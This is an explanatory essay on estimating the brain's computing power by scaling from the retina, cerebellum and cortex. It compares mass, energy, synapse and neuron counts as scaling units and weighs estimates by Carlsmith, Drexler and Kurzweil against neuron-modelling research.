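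Energy use closely tracks the number of synapses when all the synapse counts being compared come from the same set. In the visual cortex of kittens, the number of synapses per cubic millimetre rises 7.4-fold between the first and tenth weeks of life, and glucose use rises 7.5-fold. In adult humans, energy use per synapse differs by only about 10% between the frontal, visual and temporal cortex.

In children between about three and fifteen, however, visual and temporal cortex temporarily use two to three times the usual energy per synapse. Karbowski also infers constancy from the lack of a statistically significant trend in series of five to nine points, and a moderate trend could easily go undetected in so few points. But the kitten figures, at least, are hard to explain if energy use has nothing to do with synapses.

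### Energy use

A count of synapses or neurons treats active and inactive cells alike. Energy use reflects both the number of parts and their activity, since a synapse that passes more signals uses more energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy but makes up only 2% of its mass, so a region that used energy without benefiting the animal would be a serious handicap.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, K. Eric Drexler bases his estimate on neural activity. His measure, "immediate neural activity", is the activity that the brain could be applying to tasks at a given moment, excluding the formation of long-term memories. He estimates what fraction of this activity a brain would need to do the same narrow job as a given program. He then divides the computation the program uses by that fraction to get a figure for the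 whole brain.

| Task | Cost of the program (FLOP/s) | Assumed share of the brain's activity | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling ten images a second | 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 10¹³ |
| Transcribing speech | 10⁹ | 0.1% | 10¹² |
| Translating a sentence a second | 10¹¹ | 1% | 10¹³ |

Drexler states his results as the ratio of a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s machine's computing capacity to the brain's. The last column converts these ratios to FLOP/s estimates for the brain.

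Drexler's figures for the share of the brain each task uses are judgements. For images, he supposes the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, which makes up more than 10% of the brain. For speech, he supposes it uses 10% of the relevant cortex, which makes up more than 1% of the brain. For translation, he finds 1% of all brain activity plausible. He invites readers to substitute their own numbers, but argues that for early visual processing a share above 10% or below 0.1% would be difficult to defend.

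Drexler says his estimates in practice scale by the volumes of cortical areas and ignore how activity shifts between them from task to task, which he regards as cautious. He compares the brain to "mixture-of-experts" networks, which send each input to a few specialised parts and leave the rest inactive, so they can become 100 to 1,000 times larger with little extra computation. If the brain works like this, much of it is idle at any moment, and the active part accounts for a larger share of the brain's activity than of its volume.

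The energy data do not fit this picture very well. Herculano-Houzel cites measurements in which showing people images raised energy production in the visual cortex by only 8 to 12%, and touch raised it by 5% in the area that handles touch. The unused parts of a mixture-of-experts network require almost no computation, but the visual cortex without images to process still produces energy at about 90% of the rate it reaches with them. It may be busy with other work, or it may be spending most of its energy on upkeep. Either way, energy use is a poor guide to which areas are working on a given task.

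Drexler presumes that a typical piece of brain is less active than a retina in use, so he lowers Moravec's volume-based estimate from 10¹⁴ operations per second to under 10¹³. This assumes at least a tenfold difference in activity for the same volume, and he gives no measurement for it. Sarpeshkar's figures for energy use per gram are nearly the same for the retina and the brain. They don't support Drexler's adjustment, but they aren't strong evidence against it either, because Sarpeshkar partly assumed the retinal figure.

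The retina also shows that energy use doesn't always track useful work. Rods use the most energy in the dark, when there is nothing to see, and less in bright light, because they keep a current flowing across their membranes until light shuts it off.

A more general objection is that the brain uses most of its energy to move signals. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimate that the human cortex uses 0.17 watts for computation and 4.6 watts for communication, in which they include sending pulses along axons and releasing chemical signals at synapses. That is 27 times as much energy for communication as for computation, and the ratio rises to 35 in the version they published in 2021. Two regions could therefore do the same amount of computing but use very different amounts of energy if one had to send its signals further.

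But a large overhead doesn't distort the scaling if it is the same share of the total in every region. If communication took 96% of the energy everywhere, as in Levy and Calvert's energy budget for the cortex, it would cancel out of the scaling factor. Energy fails as a unit only if that percentage varies between regions, and we can't tell whether it does from a single budget for the whole cortex.

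Karbowski's 2012 model is weak evidence that the share of energy used for signalling at synapses varies between cortical regions. In the model, this share is 56% in adult human frontal and visual cortex, but only 15% in temporal cortex. (His category differs from Levy and Calvert's "computation", since they count part of what happens at a synapse as communication.) But the model fits the data for human visual and temporal cortex poorly, with correlations of 0.1 and 0.35, so the gap between 56% and 15% may well not be real.

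### How far the units disagree about one gram

Each entry in the table is the amount of a unit in a gram of one tissue divided by the amount in a gram of another, so mass is 1 by definition. The synapse figure for the cerebellum uses the rough count of 1.7 to 5.5 × 10¹², and the figure for the cortex uses 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in 630 grams of grey matter. For visual and temporal cortex, the energy figures come from Karbowski's 2014 table and the synapse figures come from the Madrid group's counts, converted to mass by treating a cubic millimetre as a milligram.

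| Tissues compared | Mass | Energy use | Synapses | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum ÷ cortical grey matter | 1 | about 1 | 0.05 to 0.16 | 17 |
| Visual cortex ÷ temporal cortex | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 2 to 6 |

Within the cortex, scaling by mass, energy or synapses gives similar estimates, so choosing the one with the best data makes little difference to the result. Scaling by neurons gives a different estimate. Between the cerebellum and the cortex, mass and energy still agree, but of synapses and neurons, one gives a higher estimate and the other a lower one.

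Mass is probably the best unit for now, provided the estimator treats white matter separately. It is easy to measure and closely tracks energy use in the tissues where both are known. Synapses have a stronger theoretical case, because a neural network performs its operations at its connections, and reliable synapse counts for the retina and cerebellum would make them a serious alternative. Neuron counts are hard to justify for scaling between regions, though they may be useful for comparing species such as parrots and monkeys.

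Comparing a program that matched a gram of cerebellum with one that matched a gram of cortical grey matter could settle much of this question. If compute scales with the number of neurons, the cerebellar program should need 17 times as many FLOP/s as the cortical one. If it scales with mass or energy use, the two should need about the same. If it scales with the number of synapses, the cerebellar program should need between a twentieth and a sixth as many FLOP/s as the cortical one, or somewhat more if the rough count omits many of the cerebellum's synapses.

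## Can regions built differently share one compute-per-unit figure?

Until someone matches two different regions with programs, the best evidence on whether they could share one figure for compute per unit comes from how their circuits work. The retina, the cerebellum and the cortex differ in several ways that might matter:

| | Retina | Cerebellum | Cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of signals | Almost all forward | Mostly forward, with a separate feedback input to each Purkinje cell | Forward, backward and sideways |
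| Learning | Adapts to light and to recent images | Learns movements | Learns throughout life |
| Form of signals | Mostly graded voltages, with pulses near the output | Pulses, very frequent in Purkinje cells | Pulses, often infrequent |
| Repetition | Similar circuits across the field of view | One circuit, almost unchanged throughout | Similar layers, with varying cell densities |
| Dendrites | Some local computation | Huge in Purkinje cells, tiny in granule cells | Large, with strong local effects |

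A thesis by Beniaguev (2023), *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, suggests that the cortex, cerebellum and hippocampus may be versions of one design with different parameters. In each, signals enter through a layer that spreads them over many cells, and leave through large output neurons that also receive feedback. The entry layer is modest in size in the cortex and very large in the cerebellum, where it consists of the granule cells. On this view, most of the cerebellum's neurons are in the layer where each neuron has the fewest inputs to combine, so its compute per neuron could be far lower than the cortex's even if the two designs are related.

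### What retina researchers told Carlsmith

Carlsmith interviewed three scientists who study the retina, and all three saw some merit in using it as a guide to the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, Meister, of Caltech, says the retina is not particularly simplistic, since it probably has a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known chemical messenger. He was sympathetic to scaling up from it to get an upper limit for the brain. But he thought it was roughly right to multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which pulses reach them, which is closer to scaling by synapses than by neurons or volume.

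Stephen Baccus of Stanford was more cautious, answering "maybe" when asked whether a cortical neuron would take about as much compute to model as a retinal one, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020*. He also said that one might expect a volume-by-volume comparison to work. Equal compute per neuron and equal compute per volume can't both be exactly right, because the retina's processing layers have about three times as many neurons per gram as cortical grey matter (83 million against 26 million). If compute per gram is equal, a cortical neuron needs about three times as much compute as a retinal one.

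E.J. Chichilnisky, also at Stanford, called the retina a very reasonable "null hypothesis" for what scientists will need to understand in the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020*, he argued that discoveries about the retina tend to be repeated in the brain 20 to 40 years later. He thought cell types matter a lot, but saw no reason to expect some to be radically simple and others radically complicated. This is hard to reconcile with the cerebellum, where a granule cell has about four inputs and a Purkinje cell has over 100,000, unless a neuron's computation depends little on its number of inputs.

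Moravec told Sandberg that the retina might do more computation per unit of tissue than the brain does on average. If so, scaling up from the retina would overestimate the whole brain's compute, which fits Meister's idea that the result is an upper limit. Carlsmith allows that the estimate could instead be too low, and points in particular to the retina's limited ability to learn.

None of the interviewees offered a measurement of compute per unit, and the interviews are better evidence about what kind of model is needed. Meister and Baccus thought fairly simple units would be enough to model the retina, without simulating each cell's biophysics. Chichilnisky wanted a model between the simplest ones and full biophysics. He also described himself as biased towards the retina, and said the data needed to settle the question for the retina would not be available for a while.

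### Wiring, learning and signals

A program needs no more compute for a feedback connection than for a forward one, so recurrence implies more compute only if it requires finer timing. In Batty and colleagues' retinal network, each layer also receives its own output from the previous time step, but these feedback links make up only about 9% of the connections (5,000 of 55,550). Baccus thought recurrence might be the trickiest difference between retina and cortex, because feedback between areas could make the exact timing of pulses important, perhaps to a millisecond. His retinal models average over 10 milliseconds, so a program with millisecond timing would need ten times as many steps per second.

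The cortex also has more connections per neuron, up to tens of thousands. This implies more compute per neuron but not per synapse.

Learning adds to the compute required if the machine has to keep learning as the brain does, but not if it only has to perform what an adult already knows. The increase may be modest. Baccus considered the known learning rules simple to implement. In artificial networks, a training step takes roughly three times as many operations as running the network, which gives some idea of the scale. Chichilnisky expected plasticity to differ between regions in degree rather than in kind. Circuits that can change need more resources and are more likely to malfunction, so he expected evolution to have produced them only where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

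The retina also adapts to light and to the statistics of its visual input, over seconds to minutes. Meister said that a model with three variables gets light adaptation about 80% right, and that the ordinary forward processing would take most of the compute.

Whether a graded connection needs more compute than one that receives pulses depends on how the program simulates them. Suppose it updates a graded connection in the retina 100 times a second, with one addition each time. A cortical synapse that receives one pulse a second needs one addition per second if the program acts only when a pulse arrives, but 1,000 if it checks every millisecond. The retinal connection therefore needs 100 times as much compute as the cortical one in the first case and a tenth as much in the second.

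Firing rates raise the same issue. Beniaguev contrasts the excitatory neurons in the cortex's upper layers, which can fire extremely rarely, with the fast-firing Purkinje cells. If a program computes when pulses arrive, higher firing rates require more compute. But the extra compute is for the synapses that receive the pulses, so a Purkinje cell's rapid output adds to the compute needed for the cells it sends to, which are outside the cerebellum's outer layer. If the program updates every connection on a fixed clock, firing rates don't affect the amount of compute.

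Repeating a circuit makes the program that simulates it shorter, but does not by itself reduce the number of operations, because each copy still has its own inputs to process. Fewer operations may be needed where neighbouring copies share intermediate results. Meister expected such regularities to let a program model a population of retinal cells with less computation than simulating each one.

### Computation inside dendrites

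The simplest neuron models treat dendrites as wires that carry all inputs to the cell body, where the model adds them up. Real dendrites can combine nearby inputs first and respond to the combination in a way a plain sum would miss. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the largest uncertainty in how much compute it takes to work out when a neuron fires.

Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith that dendritic processing can't add very much compute, because dendrites branch like a tree. Each branch sums its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on, and there can't be more of these functions than inputs. In Carlsmith's illustration, an addition takes one operation and a nonlinear function takes ten. A neuron with 1,000 inputs and no dendritic processing then takes 1,010 operations per step. Dividing its inputs among ten branches raises this to 1,120. Even with as many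 functions as inputs, the number of operations increases only about elevenfold.

Real neurons seem to have few such branches. Baccus recalled an estimate of about five per cell, and Meister thought that two units would model a cortical pyramidal cell fairly well, with about twice the compute. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review by Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), gives a higher count. It reports that the dendrites of a modelled human cell from the cortex's upper layers could produce about 25 independent local spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. For a cortical neuron with 8,600 synapses, 25 branches would add 275 operations to the original 8,610, an increase of 3%.

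The argument is weaker for a program that computes only when pulses arrive. If each of 8,600 synapses receives one pulse a second, they require 8,600 additions a second. Updating 25 branches every millisecond takes 275,000 operations a second, 32 times as many. Carlsmith makes the same point but adds that a program may not have to update the branches that often.

### A network that imitates one neuron

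The evidence for a much higher compute figure comes from work that David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex and recorded its voltage and pulses. Then they trained artificial networks to predict both, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs. They needed a network with five to eight layers, and the seven-layer version accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

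Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which sit at excitatory synapses and pass more current when the dendrite around them is already active, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch can strengthen one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated what the seven-layer network costs for each millisecond of activity:

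- First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps
- Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

At two operations per step, this comes to roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. Adding up 1,278 inputs every millisecond would take 1.3 million FLOP/s, about 15,000 times less.

The first layer accounts for 62% of the compute, so the NMDA result is smaller when measured in FLOP/s than in layers. If the smaller network also covered 35 time steps, its hidden layer would use as much compute as the large network's first layer, and removing the receptors would reduce the total by less than half. The large network needs so much compute mainly because it applies 128 filters to every input at every time step.

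The compute required also grows with the number of inputs. According to *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons*, human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 have 15,000 to 30,000 synapses each. If every synapse needed its own input, a network with the same number of layers and channels would need 1.4 to 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, though nearby synapses could probably share an input.

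The figure of 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s may be too high. Beniaguev and colleagues regard their network as an upper bound, since a smaller one might do equally well, and they were trying to predict individual pulses very precisely. Sharing computation between cells could also lower the figure. In the retina, Baccus and colleagues built a three-layer network that uses almost exactly the same amount of compute, 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, to predict the output of one ganglion cell. But predicting 2,500 ganglion cells together takes only 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, because they share every layer except the last. That works out to about 9 × 10⁶ FLOP/s per cell, less than 1/2,000 of the compute needed to predict one cell alone.

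Cortical neurons may not be able to share as much computation as ganglion cells. Neighbouring ganglion cells receive input from overlapping patches of an image through many of the same intermediate cells, whereas the first layer of the cortical network processes inputs at particular places on one cell's dendrites. Still, the comparison shows why multiplying the compute needed to imitate one cell by the number of cells can give far too high a total.

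### Predicting a neuron and doing its work

Predicting exactly what a neuron will do may take much more compute than performing the neuron's function. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't necessarily do whatever a supercomputer can. Compute per unit is meant to measure what the function requires, so a figure based on predicting cells could be far too high.

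Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test. If a neuron really has the abilities of a seven-layer network, it should be able to learn a task that such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical.

An earlier study of a simulated cell seemed to support him. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) trained a detailed model of a layer 5 cell to sort patterns into two groups. It did about as well as a perceptron, an artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

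Newer results are much better. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) introduces a method that uses a deep network trained to imitate a neuron to work out how to adjust each synapse's strength and position. A detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell trained this way classified images and sounds much more accurately than a perceptron. It also solved 10-bit parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of ten inputs are active. A perceptron can't do this, because whether each input counts for or against depends on all the others. Removing the NMDA receptors or simplifying the dendrites made the model much worse at its tasks.

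This is good evidence that dendrites can do useful computation, and it counts against Christiano's doubts, although the cell was simulated and trained by a method a brain couldn't use. But it doesn't show that the computation requires 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. An ordinary program solves 10-bit parity with nine operations, each comparing two bits. Even if the cell gave 100 answers a second, a program would need only 900 operations a second to match it, about 20 million times fewer than the network that predicts the cell uses. Classifying images and sounds takes more operations, but training a simulated neuron to do a task doesn't show that neurons in a living brain do it.

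Recordings from living brains suggest that much simpler models may often be enough. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) tried to predict whether a neuron was active from which other neurons were active at the same moment. The model adds up a weight for each active neuron and converts the total into a probability, with no separate weights for combinations of neurons.

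| Recording | Neurons recorded | Inputs the typical neuron needed | Variability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | Over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, during images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| Roundworm brain | 128 | 5 | 62% |

With 214 inputs and a new prediction every 0.03 seconds, as in the hippocampal recording, this model takes about 15,000 FLOP/s per neuron, more than a million times less than the seven-layer network. Its task is also easier, partly because its time steps are 30 times longer, so it doesn't have to reproduce the precise timing that the deep network does. Its inputs are also chosen from the recorded neurons that predict best, which may not be connected to the cell at all. Two neurons driven by the same unrecorded source will predict each other well even if neither does much computing, so Lynn's result can't rule out complicated processing of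 the actual inputs.

The number of inputs a typical neuron needed differed by no more than a factor of two between the hippocampus and the visual cortex, which is the most useful detail for choosing a scaling unit. No comparable figure is available here for the cerebellum.

### Comparing types of neuron

If some kinds of neuron are much harder to imitate than others, a single figure per neuron is less plausible. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, tested this by training a network of one fixed size, with three layers of 128 channels, on 12 models of rat cortical neurons and 12 of human ones. They turned its success at predicting pulses into an index:

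**index = log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − score)) ÷ 2**

A perfect score is 1. A score of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and a score of 0.9 gives an index of 1, so a higher index means the neuron is harder to imitate. The rat cells had indices between 0.19 and 0.25, and the human cells between 0.31 and 0.43. An earlier version of the study, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes the difference mainly to the human cells' larger and differently branched dendrites and to their NMDA receptors.

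Human cells from different layers of the cortex also differed. The three from layers 2 and 3 scored 0.42 to 0.43 on the index, and the three from layer 6 scored 0.31 to 0.40. The index is logarithmic, so small differences in it reflect larger proportional differences in error. The network's predictions fell short of a perfect score by 2.4 to 3.2 thousandths for rat cells and 4.3 to 7.2 thousandths for human ones, so the largest shortfall was three times the smallest. But because the index measures error at a fixed amount of compute, it doesn't show how much more compute the network would need to predict a human cell as well as a rat one. It can therefore be used to rank neurons, but not to assign each one a compute figure.

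All 24 models are of pyramidal cells, so the study can't show whether the cerebellum and the cortex share a rate. Shapira and colleagues describe models of human Purkinje cells, hippocampal cells and inhibitory neurons as recent first steps. Complex dendrites also occur outside the cortex. *Discrimination and learning of temporal input sequences in a cerebellar Purkinje cell model* describes a simulated Purkinje cell that can distinguish inputs arriving in different orders. A granule cell would be the most informative addition, because granule cells make up most of the brain's neurons and, with only four inputs each, can probably do little complicated processing.

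A comparison of whole networks also suggests that neuron counts don't fully capture network complexity. *Of mice and men* reconstructs the upper layers of mouse and human cortex on a computer and finds that the human networks are more complex, although human pyramidal cells are much sparser. It attributes the greater complexity to dendrite shape, after finding that neuron number and size could not explain it.

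### Does all cortex run one circuit?

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation, and that areas differ mainly in where their inputs come from and where their outputs go. If so, the compute a machine needs to match one area would be a good guide to the compute needed for the rest of the cortex. Beniaguev similarly describes the cortical circuit as a structure that recurs throughout the cortex and serves different purposes in different places.

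The best-known evidence comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for hearing. In 2000 the group reported that the ferrets' auditory cortex had developed cells tuned to the angle of lines, like those in V1, and that the ferrets could see with it. Cortex that normally handles sound can evidently learn to do some visual processing.

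Artificial networks provide weaker support. In studies that Carlsmith cites, image classifiers predict activity in the later visual area V4 and in the inferior temporal cortex, where the brain recognises objects, about as well as in V1. These classifiers repeat one kind of operation in layer after layer. However, all three areas are visual, and about half of the explainable activity in each remains unexplained. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* also sets out one proposal for a single learning rule, in which the neocortex learns from the difference between two successive states of activity. A shared circuit could apply this rule to any kind of signal.

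The main evidence against the hypothesis is that cortical areas differ visibly. Neuron density varies by a factor of up to 3.5 between them, and pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex have many more spines than those in V1. Motor cortex has hardly any layer 4, which is the entry layer in Beniaguev's general design. Chichilnisky added that neuroscientists had largely ignored differences between cell types in the cortex but had recently come to see them as critical. Mountcastle's idea could still be right if the differences are adjustments to one circuit, but adjustments this large could easily change compute per neuron severalfold. Since synapses per cubic millimetre vary much less than neurons, a common circuit is a better argument for scaling by volume or synapses than by neurons.

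Even a perfectly uniform cortex would support some estimates much more than others. If a program simulates V1's circuit closely enough to do V1's work, the same simulation with different connection strengths should be enough elsewhere in the cortex. But an image classifier may do V1's job with less compute by exploiting something special about images, such as the fact that an edge looks the same wherever it appears, and that shortcut might not be available for language or planning. Programs that match two identical pieces of cortex could then need very different amounts of compute. Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex starts from a classifier of this kind, so Mountcastle's hypothesis gives it only limited support.

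### A separate rate for each region

The estimator doesn't have to use one rate for the whole brain. The alternative is to give each region its own and add up the results:

**whole-brain compute = (rate × amount) for the cortex + (rate × amount) for the cerebellum + (rate × amount) for everything else**

The scaling method is the special case in which all the rates are equal. The sum can use different units for different regions, such as neurons in one and synapses in another. But it requires a rate for every region, and that rate has to be a guess for regions that no program has matched.

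A simple neuron model can be used to estimate compute rates for the cortex and the cerebellum. Suppose, as in Carlsmith's illustration, that each input takes one operation per millisecond and each neuron takes another ten operations per millisecond to determine whether it fires. The neuron and synapse counts for both regions are the ones used earlier.

| Cells | Number | Inputs to each | FLOP/s for each | Total FLOP/s |
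|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical neurons | 16.3 billion | 8,600 | 8.6 × 10⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Granule cells | 69 billion | 4 | 1.4 × 10⁴ | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Purkinje cells | 14 to 26 million | 100,000 to 200,000 | 1 to 2 × 10⁸ | 1.4 to 5.2 × 10¹⁵ |

The cerebellum accounts for 2 to 4% of the sum, although it has four-fifths of the neurons. Averaged over all its cells, its rate is 34,000 to 89,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The cortex's rate is 96 to 250 times higher. The totals depend heavily on updating every synapse 1,000 times a second, which may be far more often than necessary. The ratio between the regions is less sensitive to this, because updating less often would lower both rates.

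The cerebellum's share could still change if the program computes only when pulses arrive. If cerebellar synapses received ten times as many pulses as cortical ones, that share would rise to between 11 and 28%.

The next table gives the cerebellum's share for other ratios between the two rates. The last two columns give the error from applying one region's rate to the neurons in both regions.

| Cortical rate ÷ cerebellar rate, per neuron | Assumption behind the ratio | Cerebellum's share of compute | Overestimate from using the cortical rate throughout | Underestimate from using the cerebellar rate throughout |
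|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every neuron needs the same | 81% | None | None |
| 17 | Compute follows energy use | 20% | 4.2 times | 4.1 times |
| 34 | Compute follows mass, including white matter | 11% | 4.7 times | 7 times |
| 96 to 250 | Compute follows inputs, as above | 2 to 4% | 5.0 to 5.1 times | 19 to 49 times |

The cerebellum's share of the total compute drops below half once a cortical neuron needs 4.2 times as much compute as a cerebellar one, below 10% at 38 times, and below 1% at about 420 times. Above 38 times, omitting the cerebellum changes the total by less than most of the other uncertainties do.

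Applying the cortex's compute per neuron to the whole brain can overestimate the total by a factor of 5.2 at most, even if cerebellar neurons need almost no compute, because the cortex has about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Kurzweil started from the cerebellum instead, which can underestimate the total by any amount, because the cerebellar figure sets no upper limit on how much compute a cortical neuron might need.

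Carlsmith's high-end estimate multiplies the seven-layer network's 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron by 100 billion neurons to get 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. Applying the same figure only to the 16.3 billion neurons of the cortex gives 3.3 × 10²⁰, about a sixth as much. The 26 million Purkinje cells would add only 5 × 10¹⁹, even if each needed 100 times as much compute as a cortical neuron.

There is no compute-per-neuron figure for the 0.7 billion neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum. At the cortical rate, they would add 4% to the cortex's total. They would match that total only if they needed, on average, 23 times as much compute as cortical neurons.

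## How much of the spread in whole-brain estimates comes from the scaling factor?

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, argued that estimates scaled up from different parts of the brain support one another because they come out close together. He gave three:

| Reference region | Calculations per second for the region | Scaling unit | Scaling factor | Whole-brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
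| Image-processing layer of the retina | 10⁹ | Mass | 75,000 | about 10¹⁴ |
| Regions that locate sounds | 10¹¹ | Neurons | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Patch of the cerebellum | 10⁸ | Neurons | 10⁷ | 10¹⁵ |

The retinal figure is Moravec's, and the cerebellar one comes from the University of Texas simulation. The scaling unit changes after the first row, apparently because Kurzweil used Moravec's calculation as published. If Kurzweil had scaled the retina by neurons too, using the 10 million in its processing layers, his estimate from it would have been 9 × 10¹², and the three estimates would have covered a factor of about 100 instead of ten. Counting the photoreceptors as well would have widened the range to a factor of more than 1,000.

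To be cautious, Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ as his working figure rather than any of the three. He chose 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's mind, which he thought might require simulating individual neurons.

### The estimate from hearing

Lloyd Watts, founder of the sound-processing company Audience, wrote software that copies parts of the human auditory system. Among other things, it separates the voices in a teleconference and works out where each one comes from. An important clue to a sound's location is the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations per second.

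A patent application by Watts, which Kurzweil cites, describes how the program splits the sound from each microphone into frequency channels, looks for matching features in the two sets of channels, and compares their times. In a person, the inner ear does the first step mechanically, before any neuron is involved. If Watts's figure includes that step, it covers work that the brain's neurons don't do, and the whole-brain estimate is too high.

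The neuron share is just as uncertain. Kurzweil wrote that the auditory cortex regions responsible hold "at least 0.1 percent" of the brain's neurons, without giving a count. A larger share means a smaller scaling factor, so his assumption makes 10¹⁴ the upper limit. A share of 1% would give 10¹³. But brainstem neurons make the first comparison of arrival times, and there are far fewer of them. If Watts's program mainly does what those neurons do, the right share could be well below 0.1% and the estimate well above 10¹⁴. Carlsmith lists the estimate with a share of 0.1%, leaving out the "at least", and says he has not tried to vet it.

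### Four regions in the same units

The next table scales Kurzweil's three regions and the visual cortex by the same units. The retinal row uses only the processing layers. For hearing, 0.1% of the brain's neurons is 86 million. At the cortex's average density, these neurons weigh 6.5 grams and have about 7 × 10¹¹ synapses. The visual rows use Carlsmith's three cases, with 500 million to a billion neurons in V1. All synapse estimates use AI Impacts' total of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ for the brain.

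| Reference region | By mass | By neurons | By synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹² | at least 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Hearing, on Kurzweil's share | at most 2 × 10¹³ | at most 10¹⁴ | at most 2 to 4 × 10¹³ |
| Visual cortex, low case | 2 × 10¹³ | 3 to 5 × 10¹³ | 2 to 4 × 10¹³ |
| Visual cortex, middle case | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 to 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 to 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Visual cortex, high case | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
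| Cerebellum | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |

Scaling all four regions by the same unit does not make their whole-brain estimates agree. With the middle case for the visual cortex, the highest estimate is about 500 times the lowest when scaled by mass, 300 to 600 times when scaled by neurons, and 900 to 3,000 times when scaled by synapses. Kurzweil used a mixture of two units for his three regions, and using any single unit for all three gives a wider range than his mixture does.

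Scaling by mass gives much more consistent results with the low case for the visual cortex. The retina, hearing and the visual cortex then all give whole-brain estimates between 1 and 2 × 10¹³, and only the cerebellum is far off. But the low and middle cases differ a hundredfold because of two numbers that Carlsmith largely guessed, the fraction of the visual cortex in use and the extra compute needed to match a person. Different guesses could make the visual cortex agree with almost any other region.

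The high figure from scaling the cerebellum by mass isn't strong evidence against using mass either. Moravec and Watts estimated what an efficient program needs to get a result, while the Texas group's figure reflects the detail in its neuron models, so it would probably be too high whichever unit was used to scale it. The table therefore refutes Kurzweil's claim that the estimates agree, but it doesn't show which unit is right.

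### Network models of the retina

The estimates so far use Moravec's figure of a billion operations a second for the retina. Carlsmith also worked out how much compute two neural networks would need, assuming they were good enough to replace a retina. Researchers had trained both to predict the pulses that ganglion cells send in response to natural scenes, which are harder to model than the flashing spots and moving bars of older experiments.

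Niru Maheswaranathan, Baccus and colleagues built the first of these networks in 2019, using recordings from salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses. The cells' own reliability was 0.8, so a better model could not have improved on this by much. The network has three layers and needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a single ganglion cell, a total that hardly rises as more cells share it.

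The total for the human retina's million ganglion cells therefore depends on how many can share a network:

| Ganglion cells sharing one network | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for the retina |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10, as in a typical experiment | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 676, the size of the network's last layer | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 2,500, the number of pixels in its input | 9 × 10⁶ | 9 × 10¹² |

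Carlsmith used the last row, rounded to 10¹³, and said he was unsure how to choose the number of cells per network. Baccus could easily imagine 676 cells sharing a network. Using a separate network for each cell is surely wasteful. Still, the number of cells per network can change the estimate by more than three orders of magnitude, as much as all five scaling units together.

Batty and colleagues trained the second network on primate cells. It captured about 80% of the variation that a model could in principle explain. It uses 100,000 operations per time step, or roughly 10⁸ a second. Carlsmith was unsure how many cells could share a network and assumed one network per cell, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina. If ten cells could share a network with little extra computation, the total would fall to about 10¹³.

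These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. Part of the gap exists because predicting a cell's exact pulses is harder than detecting edges and motion. Moravec also left out some of what the retina does. But Carlsmith would be surprised if the missing functions took four or five orders of magnitude more compute, assuming Moravec's figures for edges and motion are right. Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist Carlsmith interviewed, expected those figures to be accurate.

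Other signs suggest that the networks are larger than necessary. Nobody had shown that a smaller one would fail. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 takes in about 150,000 values per picture, 60 times as many as the salamander network, yet labels ten pictures a second with half the compute. It must do some of the retina's work, such as finding edges, along with much that the retina doesn't do.

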